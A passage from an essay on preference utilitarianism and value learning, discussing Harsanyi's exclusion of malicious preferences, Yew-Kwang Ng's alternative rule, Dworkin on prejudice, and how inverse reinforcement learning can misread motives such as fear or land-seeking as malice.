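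Harsanyi also dealt with false beliefs, by counting what people would want if they had the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. His *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* likewise distinguishes actual from informed preferences. The heretic needs protection from malice as well as from false beliefs, since correcting the beliefs wouldn't save him from malice.

Mistaking fear for malice is more dangerous when the fear is justified than in this example, where the error never leads to the heretic's death. If a minority took up arms against people who really meant to kill them, and a program mistook their motive for hatred, it would give no weight to their wish to be safe. Israelis and Palestinians each attributed the other side's violence mainly to hatred, so a program that learned motives from either side's accounts could exclude much of what the other side wanted.

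The main objection to Harsanyi's rule of excluding malicious preferences is that it seems arbitrary. If preferences count because satisfying them is good for the people who have them, a malicious preference should count too, even if the victim's suffering usually outweighs it. To exclude it, we need a moral standard that doesn't come from adding up preferences. Harsanyi could reply that goodwill supplies this standard, but a critic may say that goodwill towards a malicious person includes wanting them to get what they want.

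The economist Yew-Kwang Ng offers a less selective rule. He would ignore all concern for other people's welfare, kind or malicious, except where it affects someone's happiness. This treats love and hatred alike, and avoids counting a person's welfare again each time someone else cares about it. But it would still count a sadist's pleasure in another person's pain, which Harsanyi wanted to leave out.

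The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1977 that prejudice can be so bound up with what people want for themselves that in practice nobody can separate the two. Inverse reinforcement learning runs into a similar problem even when the motives are separate. Ruler A wanted only land, but the maximum margin method made him look purely malicious, and the Bayesian average about half malicious. Under Harsanyi's rule, a machine using the first estimate would disregard everything the ruler wanted, and one using the second would disregard about half.
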